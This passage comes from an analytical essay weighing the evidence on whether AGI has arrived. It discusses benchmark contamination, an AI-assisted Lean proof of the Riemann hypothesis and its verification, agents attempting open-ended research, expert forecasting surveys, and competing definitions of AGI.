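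The foundation therefore made the secret games of ARC-AGI-3 quite different from the public ones. But companies had several months to train on similar games before Astra's launch, and outside testers cannot inspect the training data. If OpenAI trained Astra on such games, Astra still had to discover the rules of each secret game, so its score would still be evidence of learning, but weaker evidence that it can learn as well in unfamiliar situations that do not look like games.

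Companies can also choose which results to publish. Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication, according to TNW. The listed hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. Two Stanford researchers use the term "benchmaxxing" for re-running tests under different conditions until the number improves. Such selection matters little for Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, because ARC Prize ran the test itself and published all six scores with the adapter, the lowest of which was 96.7%.

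*How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* proposes that human judges design the tasks and reveal them only during the test. Developers would then have much less to train on, and judges could follow up any weakness they noticed. But scores would be hard to compare, since one judge might set much easier tasks than another. Legg's plan to have teams search for months for a weak point has the same drawback. But if many people tried hard and failed to find an ordinary mental task that a system could not learn, that would be stronger evidence of generality than any benchmark score.

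## What mathematics, paid work and the physical world show

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis had gone unproved since 1859, so its proof could not have leaked into a model's training data as benchmark answers do. Elon Musk concluded that superintelligence had arrived. Yann LeCun answered that cars cannot drive themselves everywhere and robots cannot match a child. Studies of AI agents in research and programming show more mixed results than either man's examples.

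### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann studied the zeta function, which for any number $s$ greater than 1 equals

$$\zeta(s) = \sum_{n=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{n^s} = \prod_{p \text{ prime}} \frac{1}{1 - p^{-s}}.$$

The sum runs over all positive whole numbers and the product over the primes, so the function contains information about how often primes occur. Mathematicians extend it to complex numbers, which have a real and an imaginary part. The extended function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have a real part of 1/2.

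If he was right, a simple estimate of the number of primes is never far off. There are 78,498 primes up to one million, and Carl Friedrich Gauss's method gives about 78,627, an error of 129 (Datta, 2026, *Claude AI-led proof may have finally unlocked 167-year-old math riddle*). Under the hypothesis, the error for primes up to $x$ stays below $\sqrt{x}\,\ln x / (8\pi)$ for every $x$ above about 2,700, which allows an error of about 550 at one million. A computer can check this for particular values of $x$, but not for all of them.

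### What Alpöge and Claude each did

Alpöge built on a 1969 proof by Sergei Stepanov of a similar statement in a simpler setting, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*. Stepanov's method limits the number of solutions of an equation by constructing a polynomial that is zero at each of them. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeated ones. If it has a zero repeated $m$ times at each of $N$ solutions, then

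$$N m \le D, \qquad \text{so} \qquad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

If the polynomial has degree 1,000, there can be at most 1,000 solutions when each zero occurs once, but at most 100 when each occurs ten times. Stepanov used derivatives to ensure that the zeros repeat, but whole numbers have no derivatives. Alpöge says he found a chain of transformations that could replace them, and that Claude worked out how long the chain had to be. For primes up to $X$, the chain has $\sqrt{X}$ transformations, or 1,000 for primes up to a million.

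Alpöge says he chose the direction. He saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified version of the problem and found the corresponding setting for the real one. Claude then supplied much of the technical argument and, he wrote, "far outpaced me near the finish line". He admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out.

Outsiders cannot check this account because, as Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* points out, Alpöge has not revealed his prompts or how much computation he used. His employer, Anthropic, had gone public the day before, so it gains from a story in which Claude is brilliant. But Alpöge had wanted to solve this problem since his youth, which gave him a strong personal reason to claim more of the credit than he did.

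Other mathematicians also think his part was large. Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*, a blog post that reproduces part of a newspaper report, quotes Steven Strogatz of Cornell University comparing the pair to "a very skillful jockey riding a really fast horse". Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* says that this result, unlike other recent AI results, seems to have required the expertise of the person guiding the model.

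An earlier attempt supports this view. According to Anthropic, someone had already asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, and it failed, although it produced a new result about the zeros. Alpöge had not solved the problem alone either, but together they needed about six weeks. But a better model may explain part of the difference. International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* observes that Alpöge's announcement did not specify the version of Claude.

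### How computers checked 17 million lines

Alpöge released about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a programming language for mathematical proofs, instead of a conventional paper. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from Lean's axioms and earlier steps. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* contrasts the kernel, which applies fixed rules literally, with a language model, which is statistical and can make mistakes.

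The code may still prove a statement other than the Riemann Hypothesis, the author may have added an assumption, or the kernel may have a bug. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (21 November 2026) addresses all three possibilities and expresses "full confidence" in the proof.

- **The statement.** Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained the Riemann hypothesis in a form that experts had vetted. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly this one.
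- **The assumptions.** An author could declare the hypothesis itself an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the five main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.
- **The kernel.** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the same exported proof, a file of over 61 gigabytes. Assuming standard set theory, there is also a formal guarantee that two of these checkers never accept an invalid argument.

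The first risk, that a Lean statement doesn't match the mathematical claim, is easy to underestimate. On 23 November, Anthropic posted another Lean proof by Claude, about the difficulty of algebraic calculations. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) reports that, according to the paper, only AI readers had judged whether the Lean statements matched the mathematical claims. The Riemann proof doesn't have this weakness, because people had agreed on the statement beforehand.

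Sutherland ran his checks with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Alpöge's employer. But the results came from the proof checkers, and anyone with a large enough computer can download the file and repeat the work. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* reports that Michael Rubinstein did so at the University of Waterloo and found no errors. According to Inc. Russia, Sutherland had finished his checks by 27 November, and all the main ones had succeeded.

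Luke Sernau and collaborators have also condensed the proof to roughly 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and this version has passed several independent checks. So there was very little doubt at the end of November that the proof was correct. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as open. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance by mathematicians and a wait of at least two years, so the listing is not evidence of errors in the proof.

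Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto considers the proof extremely likely to be correct but says that no human understands it yet, according to ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann*. One expert told Quanta Magazine that Alpöge's outline read as if an insane person had written it, and that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously.

Another mathematician may have reached the same result without AI. Alessandro Masullo, who works independently in Rome, released an incomplete 900-page draft on the same day, after almost 12 years of work. The draft takes a completely different approach. Masullo's former doctoral adviser, Brian Conrad, calls it credible and without major gaps, though Datta mentions gaps in the logic.

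### OpenAI's Navier-Stokes result

The Navier-Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density, the main one is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t} + (u \cdot \nabla)u = \nu \Delta u - \nabla p + f,$$

where $u$ is the velocity at each point, $p$ the pressure, $\nu$ the viscosity and $f$ any outside force. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed in a finite time, which they call blowing up. On 8 September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had proved that it can. Scientific American reported that OpenAI had certified the proof in Lean.

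The result concerns the version of the problem with an outside force, which the prover may choose as long as it is smooth. It is still eligible, because the Clay institute's official problem statement also accepts a breakdown under a suitable smooth force. The institute has not recognised a solution, and its two-year rule would not yet allow it to. On 20 November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

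The originality of OpenAI's approach is disputed. Buckmaster alleges that the company took up the problem after learning that he and Alpöge were using a particular method on a related problem, which OpenAI denies. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) traces Buckmaster and Alpöge's work to a programme that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa started. OpenAI's run reportedly cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems in parallel. If OpenAI's model started from a human hint, its proof is still an achievement, but it is weaker evidence that the model can find a promising approach by itself.

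### Do these proofs refute the charge of recombination?

Critics who say that LLMs only recombine known material usually mean that LLMs cannot find valuable combinations unless people have already made very similar ones. Recombination alone would not distinguish LLMs from mathematicians, because in one sense every proof recombines known material. Alpöge's proof derives everything from three axioms and a fixed set of rules, as would any human's proof in Lean.

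The Riemann proof is evidence against the stronger claim, but critics can reply by pointing to Alpöge's role. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, said in March that a proof would need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. Alpöge says the plan to combine the two ideas was his. Critics can therefore argue that he made the connection and Claude only carried it out. However, Claude suggested the length of the chain, which Alpöge singles out as a surprise.

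Results with less human guidance are better evidence. In May, OpenAI's model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among $n$ points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Tim Gowers observed that the model had used deep mathematics by humans, but thought no human deserved credit for the solution. In October, AI produced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis in which every zero of the zeta function has a real part below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have worked through the proof, and one called its implications "staggering", according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026).

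For mathematics, these cases refute the strong charge but not the narrower one that LLMs have not yet created a concept or theory that changes how people think about a subject. Mathematicians cannot judge whether the Riemann proof contains such a concept or theory until they understand it.

### Does depth in mathematics imply breadth?

Before the proof, many people thought that proving the Riemann hypothesis would be a sign of much more than mathematical skill. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, called it the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. Understanding AI instead raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

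In mathematics, a model can make many attempts and have each one checked automatically. Suppose a proof consists of 100 intermediate results, and a model finds each one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 per attempt. If the proof checker Lean checks every result separately, the model needs about 100,000 attempts on average. If the model could learn only whether the whole proof was right, it would need about $1{,}000^{100} = 10^{300}$. Automatic checking can therefore turn an unreliable model into a strong prover, provided that a person or program has chosen sensible intermediate results. The same method would not work for planning a wedding, because the wedding cannot be held repeatedly to test the plan.

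Claude's performance was uneven even within this project. When Alpöge asked it to write the proof out in words, it produced more than 250,000 pages, which he considers unreadable. The draft had about one page for every 68 lines of code, so it was roughly as long as the code would be if printed.

Software cannot check a physical theory the way Lean checks a proof. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford who also works for OpenAI, posted an 83-page theory of quantum gravity he had developed with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists dispute it, and nobody has verified it. Lean could at most confirm the mathematics, and only observations can show whether nature behaves as the theory describes.

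The proof is still some evidence of breadth. It draws on many branches of number theory, and writing it in Lean is a form of programming. It also counts against confident predictions about what AI will not be able to do soon. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions, had given a 10% chance that another Millennium Prize problem would be solved by the end of the year. In October, Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come by 2050.

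### Research without an agreed answer

AI research requires much the same skills in mathematics and programming as these proofs, but the researcher also has to decide what would count as a good answer. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the results. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the papers' original authors rejected both resulting studies. A further run on one paper with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

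The experiment separates carrying out research from judging it, and OpenAI's employees also said that people still lead in judging. But two cases are too few to establish a success rate. If authors would accept a share $a$ of such studies, they would reject both with probability $(1-a)^2$, which is 25% if $a$ is 50% and about 5% if $a$ is 78%. Authors who have already answered a question may also be reluctant to accept a different answer. NeurIPS itself rejects about three in four submissions, though nearly all come from trained researchers.

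Both models now have stronger successors, so the result may already be out of date. It still shows that an agent can complete every technical step of a project and fail to answer the question in a way experts accept, a failure that no proof checker would have caught.

### More code, fewer extra products

The 17 million lines that shrank to 76,000 are an extreme example of how poorly the amount of code measures what it achieves. Demirer, Musolff and Yang examined this problem in ordinary software. MIT Sloan's summary, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026), reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

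At the top figure, coding activity grew to 2.8 times its earlier level and releases to 1.3 times, so each release now takes more than twice as much activity. A bottleneck could explain this. Suppose coding makes up a share $s$ of the work behind a release, AI makes it 2.8 times as fast, and everything else takes as long as before. Output then grows by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/2.8},$$

which equals 1.3 when $s$ is about 36%. On this explanation, the AI does its part well, and people spend most of their time on testing, design and decisions. But the extra activity may also include code that nobody needs, or companies may be putting more into each release. The three totals cannot distinguish between these explanations.

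Downloads are even harder to interpret as a measure of AI ability. People have a limited number of uses for new software, so a thousand good new calendar apps would mostly take users from one another. The lack of extra downloads therefore shows that AI had added little that users wanted, but not that it wrote bad programs. This fits Kapoor and Narayanan's expectation that benefits will arrive much more slowly than abilities.

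### LeCun's reply to Musk

According to El Cronista, Musk called the Riemann proof a feat "achieved by superintelligence" the day before he welcomed the world to the singularity. LeCun's reply on 22 November, which NDTV quotes in full, gives three examples of what such an intelligence should be able to do. He said that cars still do not have level 5 autonomy, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and companies such as Musk's have billions of hours of data. He also said that no robot comes close to what an 8-year-old can do without training, and implied that a comparison with cats would be even more embarrassing.

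One person who replied to him online objected that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. That is true, but 17 years at 16 waking hours a day is about 99,000 hours, and a billion hours of driving data is about 10,000 times as much. Counting the teenager's whole life therefore leaves most of the gap. Evolution may explain part of what remains, and repetition in the data may explain another part, since a thousand hours of motorway driving add little to the first ten.

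Another commenter wrote that superhuman self-driving cars already take paying passengers. Waymo has run driverless taxis in American cities for several years. They operate at level 4, meaning they need no human driver within set limits, such as a particular area or type of weather. Level 5 removes those limits and requires a car to drive wherever a competent person could. LeCun and the commenter can both be right, because LeCun is talking about how widely a car can drive and the commenter about how well it drives within its limits.

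The word "superhuman" also needs evidence, and the commenter gave none. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. A driverless fleet that was exactly as safe would cover $m$ million miles without a death with probability

$$e^{-m/100}.$$

That is 37% for 100 million miles and 5% for 300 million. A company therefore needs hundreds of millions of miles to show that its cars kill fewer people, though it can compare minor crashes much sooner. Even an excellent record in mapped cities would be weak evidence of how safely the cars drive on a mountain road in a snowstorm.

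Neither side's driving example is strong evidence about LLMs. Driverless taxis use systems built for driving, as Deep Blue was built for chess, so their success doesn't show that Claude is general. For the same reason, the absence of level 5 cars shows a limit of AI as a whole rather than of LLMs in particular, and nobody has tested whether Claude could learn to drive from 20 hours of lessons. LeCun's point about robots is stronger because it concerns a wide range of everyday tasks. None of the replies NDTV quotes addresses it.

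His examples count against Musk's claim if superintelligence includes control of a body, but they do not show that it is far away. Alex Turner, a former researcher at Google DeepMind, told an NDTV conference in October that some models were already superhuman in particular fields but struggled with tasks people find easy. He still thought superintelligence could be only a year to 18 months away.

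### Which definitions of AGI are at stake

AGI is commonly defined as a system that can do almost all human cognitive tasks. By that definition, the Riemann proof adds great depth at one task but none of the everyday abilities that are still missing. The proof matters more for Legg's full AGI, which includes new scientific theories, and for the superhuman level of evidence that Chen and colleagues described in *Nature*. Their case did not depend on evidence at that level, but the proof is a strong candidate for a revolutionary discovery. If Masullo's draft holds up, the work was superhuman mainly in its speed, which depended on a human's years of preparation.

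The rejected research studies are also relevant to full AGI and to forecasts that AI will soon improve itself without people. They provide almost no evidence about Legg's minimal AGI, because the typical adult could not produce an acceptable NeurIPS paper either.

Software output is most relevant to OpenAI's Charter, which defines AGI by economically valuable work. The gap between code and releases suggests that people still do much of that work, even in the industry where AI is strongest. But the Charter also requires high autonomy, and Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied people using AI, so their figures don't measure how well AI would do alone.

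Driving and robots matter only for the two definitions that include physical tasks. LeCun and his co-authors include such tasks in their definition of superhuman adaptable intelligence, and the Charter's definition covers driving, cleaning and building because they are economically valuable. The Charter's definition refers to "systems" in the plural, however, so a collection of specialised machines that separately prove theorems, drive taxis and clean houses might eventually satisfy it, even if no single machine was general.

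## Why agreement is so low

Two researchers can accept all the evidence about proofs, software and robots and still disagree about whether AGI exists. In October 2026, the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had published on AI. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 22.3% said AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, 19.4% expected it in three to five years, and 3.9% said nobody can build it.

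### What the surveys asked

In a widely quoted result, 76% of respondents to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI (AAAI, 2025). The society surveyed its own community and received 475 responses. Two thirds of respondents worked mainly at universities, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth of all respondents were students. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only 31% chose robots and other embodied AI, so the AGI question may also have had far fewer than 475 answers.

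The answers are also old. AAAI published them in March 2025, five months before GPT-5 came out and 18 months before GPT-6 Astra. AAAI also did not ask when AGI will arrive or whether it is possible, so someone who expects a new idea to produce AGI by 2028 could answer "very unlikely".

Many researchers seem to think this way. In the Cybernews survey, 54 people said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, and 68 said it exists or will arrive within five years. If all 103 respondents answered both questions, at least 19 (54 + 68 − 103) gave both answers.

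AI Impacts, a research group that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, asks when machines will reach certain capabilities. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 but not published until September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues, and analysed 1,580 responses. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey. But when the question was when machines could take over every occupation, the date was 2098.

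An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks. The previous round had the same problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. AI Impacts does not know why the gap is so large. In the latest round, asking about occupations instead of tasks moved the date by 56 years, about three times as much as eight years of progress in AI had.

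The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the views of a standing panel in April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members predicted when most of the panel would agree that such a system exists, which could be later than when it first exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance of such agreement before 2100, and a median date of 2050 if it happens by then. The chance of agreement by 2050 is therefore about 40% (0.8 × 0.5), and it reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

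In an older survey by the research centre Imagining the Digital Future, 45% of experts thought a scientific consensus that AGI has been achieved was likely by 2040, and 49% thought it unlikely.

Anyone can make forecasts on the website Metaculus. One of its questions is about a "weakly general" system that passes a few fixed tests, including an old Atari game. Another, about the "first general AI system", also requires a robot that can assemble a model car.

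| Source | Asked | What has to happen | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, tasks | December 2024 | machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| AI Impacts, occupations | December 2024 | machines could do every occupation | 2098 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | April–May 2026 | most of the panel agrees that AGI exists | 2050, if before 2100 |
| Metaculus, weakly general | July 2026 | one system passes a few fixed tests | August 2028 |
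| Metaculus, first general | July 2026 | one system passes harder tests, including a robotic one | October 2032 |

These dates can all be right at once. A system could pass the Atari test in 2028 and still be too expensive to meet the institute's definition. Slow progress in robotics would delay the second Metaculus date but not the institute's, because the institute counts only non-physical tasks.

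The groups making the forecasts also differ. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. AI Impacts, however, thinks its sample contains too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues from which it drew its sample. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, an 80,000 Hours review of forecasts by five kinds of expert, found that every group had shortened its estimates in recent years and that none was especially reliable.

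### Disagreement and uncertainty

A wide range of forecasts can come from people who disagree, or from people who are each unsure. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, separated the two for the institute's panel and found that each accounted for about half of the total variation. For a forecast date $Y$, the calculation is

$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \underbrace{E[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid \text{expert})]}_{\text{uncertainty}} + \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(E[Y \mid \text{expert}])}_{\text{disagreement}}.$$

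Suppose one expert's forecast centres on 2040 and another's on 2060, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The uncertainty and disagreement terms are both 100, giving a combined standard deviation of about 14 years. If both experts centred their forecasts on 2050 instead, the standard deviation would still be 10 years, so even complete agreement would remove less than a third of the spread.

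The panel's short-term forecasts show how quickly expert opinion can become outdated. In the spring of 2026, the median expert expected the longest time horizon at 80% success to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a model with a horizon of 3.1 hours. The median expert in Murphy and colleagues' survey had also given a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040, and Alpöge and Claude's proof came a year later.

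### One system under five definitions

Different definitions explain some of the disagreement, because the same facts about GPT-6 Astra lead to different verdicts:

| Definition of AGI | Is Astra AGI? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Agüera y Arcas: a system that can attempt an open-ended range of tasks | Yes | users can describe almost any task to it in words |
| Cybernews survey: a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, including unfamiliar ones | Arguably | it does well in mathematics and unfamiliar games, but "wide range" has no fixed meaning |
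| Legg's minimal AGI: the cognitive tasks most people can do, with no weak point found in months of searching | Not shown | in September, Legg still thought it premature to declare AGI achieved |
| Forecasting Research Institute: better than top professionals in every non-physical occupation | No | in October, OpenAI's agents completed only 35% of four- to eight-hour research tasks without help |
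| Bach: a system that learns and reasons much better than people after reading far less | No | like other LLMs, it learned from far more text than anyone could read |

Better performance would not change all of these verdicts. If Astra's successor outperformed top professionals at everything, it would satisfy the institute's definition but still fail Bach's, which depends on how the system learned.

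Differing definitions can't be the whole explanation, because Cybernews gave its respondents one definition and their answers still ranged from "it exists" to "never". Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?*, a French report on the survey, treats the split as a sign of disagreement about what AGI means. That may be partly right, since respondents could interpret "wide range" differently. It is less convincing for the institute's panel, which still disagrees a great deal even though its questions specify in detail what counts.

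### Which tasks count most

Weighting is a further source of disagreement, because people who accept the same definition may still care about different tasks. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that no system is general in itself. A complete claim, in his view, has the form

$$\mathrm{AGI}(A \mid \mathcal{T}, \mu, \Pi, B).$$

$A$ is the system, $\mathcal{T}$ is a set of tasks, and $\mu$ is a distribution that determines how often each task comes up. $\Pi$ is the scoring method, and $B$ is the budget of computation, memory, time and other resources. Without $\mu$, he says, "$A$ is AGI" has no definite meaning, just as "the station is on the left" has no definite meaning unless you know which way the speaker is facing.

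Suppose that office work consists of two tasks, answering self-contained questions and continuing projects that began months ago. A model scores 0.95 on questions and 0.20 on projects, while an experienced employee scores 0.60 and 0.90. If questions make up a share $w$ of the work, their average scores are

$$\text{model: } 0.95w + 0.20(1-w), \qquad \text{employee: } 0.60w + 0.90(1-w).$$

The two averages are equal when $w$ is two thirds. If questions make up 80% of an office's work, the model scores 0.80 and the employee 0.66. If they make up half, the model scores 0.575 and the employee 0.75. A legal adviser and a construction manager could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the model is at human level, and both could be right about their own work.

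Majumdar's proof puts all the weight on a task the system does well, then all of it on one the system does badly, with the pass mark between the two scores. The proof works for any system that is better at some tasks than at others, including a person. Majumdar accepts that human competence also depends on the distribution of tasks.

He also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a system lose its generality, but his theorem proves less than that. Such a small change could do this only to a system already at the limit of allowed failures. If a general system may fail at up to 10% of tasks, one that fails at 2% would lose its status only after about 8% of the tasks had been replaced with ones it fails.

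Majumdar uses the same framework to conclude that predicting a date for AGI is a category error unless the forecaster specifies the tasks and the scoring. This is a fair criticism of many public statements, including Huang's "AGI has arrived", but it hardly applies to the institute's forecast, which specifies the occupations, the standard and the maximum cost.

Another of his theorems shows that a system's lowest average score across all possible distributions of tasks equals its score on its worst task. If the model's score on projects rose from 0.20 to 0.90, it would match or beat the employee however the tasks were weighted. Weighting causes so much disagreement about LLMs because their abilities are so uneven, and it would cause less if developers fixed the models' worst weaknesses.

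### Who changed the standard?

Enthusiasts say sceptics invent a new requirement whenever a machine meets the old one. Sceptics say companies have weakened the definition of AGI so they can claim success. Musser describes both tendencies, saying that the field redrew the line between human and machine to keep them apart after machines mastered chess and Go and learned to converse, and that the leading AI companies are now trying to erase it.

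It can be reasonable to drop a test after a machine passes it. How much a success should change someone's mind depends on how likely it would have been without general intelligence:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{general})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{not general})}.$$

A sceptic might think a new chess program has a 10% chance of being generally intelligent, or odds of 1 to 9. She believes a general program would have a 90% chance of beating the world champion, and a narrow one a 5% chance. If the program wins, she should multiply her odds by 18 (90% divided by 5%), which makes them 2 to 1. But if she then learns that a narrow program can win just as often by searching enormous numbers of positions, that ratio becomes 1 and her odds return to 1 to 9, because chess was a poor test of general intelligence.

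This defence is weaker against LLMs. Different specialised programs mastered chess and Go, whereas a single language model can pass law exams, write software and discuss a poem. A sceptic who dismisses all these tests needs to explain how the model passed each one without general ability. Training on similar material explains some of these successes, but it does not explain a new proof well.

Sceptics as a group can also appear to change their standard when no individual has. Suppose that a win at chess would convince 40 of 100 sceptics, a conversation that passes for human would convince another 30, and only a scientific revolution would convince the last 30. After machines have done the first two, the only sceptics left are the 30 who demanded a scientific revolution from the start. Someone who compares them with the sceptics of 1990 will think that sceptics have changed their standard.

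The charge against enthusiasts is true of some but not others. Agüera y Arcas used much the same standard in 2026 as in 2023. Brockman, by contrast, welcomed the AGI era without claiming that Astra met the definition in OpenAI's Charter. Other people have raised the standard by using the term to mean superintelligence.

Checking whether someone has changed position requires a record of what they said before the result. The bet between Marcus and Brundage is one such record, and LeCun and Browning's 2022 claim about systems "trained on language alone" is another.

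### Money, reputation and fear

Some people suspect that the other side believes what suits its interests. In *Startups and academics clash* (Barfield, 2025), the computer scientist Kristian Kersting says of AI companies' investments that "they have to pay off".

Critics have interests too. LeCun and Sutton are developing alternatives to LLMs, and their work would look less necessary if LLMs were enough to reach AGI. Universities can rarely afford to train the largest models, so academics gain influence if progress depends on new ideas rather than more computing power. Fear of being replaced can bias people in either direction. A translator may prefer to think that machines will never match her, or she may exaggerate their abilities to win support for regulation.

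People at AI companies expect more from the technology than others do. NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery* reports that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults in August 2026 and 44% in September. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) found a similar divide in interviews with 25 leading researchers, with those at universities more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

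Financial interest is only one possible explanation. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University told Barfield that people who are optimistic about present techniques are more likely to join the companies that use them. If so, some employees were optimistic before they owned any shares. Employees may also know more about AI than other people do. Among Anthropic's staff, 59% said AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less, compared with 26% of American adults who use AI at work. The survey cannot separate these explanations, because the same people hold the shares, chose the job and use the newest models every day.

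Views about AGI also tend to go with views about policy. According to Tech Brew (2025), researchers who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour fast development and to expect more benefits than risks. This makes it harder for either side to concede a point about what the machines can do, because doing so may seem to weaken its case on regulation.

A strong motive for making a claim does not make the claim false. If a chip seller would announce AGI whether or not it had arrived, the fraction in the formula above is 1, and the announcement should not change a listener's opinion in either direction. A statement against the speaker's interest is stronger evidence. For example, OpenAI gains nothing obvious from publishing figures that show its agents failing at most longer research tasks. Evidence that does not depend on anyone's word, such as the computer-checked Riemann proof,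 is better still.

### The dispute without the word

The philosopher David Chalmers's 2011 paper *Verbal Disputes* describes a way to tell whether a dispute is only about words. The parties stop using the disputed term and check whether they still disagree about any claim that was part of the original dispute. If they do, the dispute is at least partly about facts or values, and if they don't, it was probably verbal.

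William James gave a well-known example of a verbal dispute. A man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them, and people disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. If they ban the phrase "go round", they have nothing left to argue about, because they agree that he is north, east, south and west of the squirrel in turn and that he never gets behind its back.

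For AGI, the ban must also cover close substitutes such as "general intelligence" and "human-level". Part of the dispute then disappears, because Agüera y Arcas and Goertzel can accept each other's claims. Agüera y Arcas says that people can ask an LLM for an open-ended range of things, and Goertzel says that Astra only does faster what he could do himself.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel replaces vague claims about AGI with specific questions, such as when self-driving cars will account for 20% of American ride-hailing trips (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025).

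Several disagreements survive the ban. The table gives an observation that should change the minds of people on each side:

| Remaining question | Should move people who answer no | Should move people who answer yes |
|---|---|---|
| Can an agent with fixed weights keep getting better at a job? | over a year, its error rate falls as steadily as a new employee's | it stops improving after a few weeks, however many notes it keeps |
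| Can current systems learn ordinary mental tasks that nobody prepared them for? | teams search for months and find no task that most adults can learn but the system cannot | outsiders still find such tasks within an afternoon for each new model |
| Can an LLM be the main planner for a robot in the physical world? | an LLM-controlled robot does housework in unfamiliar homes, and does it worse with a weaker LLM | robots with a separate world model succeed, and a better LLM adds nothing |
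| Will fast progress on software tests carry over to messier work? | the horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks reaches about 34 hours by December 2027 | it is still below about 7 hours |
| Can AI choose promising research directions? | experts adopt an important new concept from a model that worked without human hints | much stronger models still need people to choose the approach |
| Will able systems take over much office work quickly? | AI does half of it within three years of being able to do nearly all of it | people still do most of it ten years later |

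In the first test, the employer would have to keep the same version of the model all year. Otherwise an improvement might come from a new release rather than from experience. The second test would also provide evidence for or against Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that machines will fail constantly renewed tests. In the third, the comparison with a weaker LLM would show whether the LLM is doing the planning.

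The figures in the fourth row start from a horizon of about 3 hours on OpenAI's internal tasks in October 2026. Over fourteen months, doubling every four months would raise it to 34 hours (3.5 doublings), while doubling once a year would raise it to just under 7. If the result fell in between, both sides could still defend their positions. The comparison also requires OpenAI to keep the difficulty of the tasks constant.

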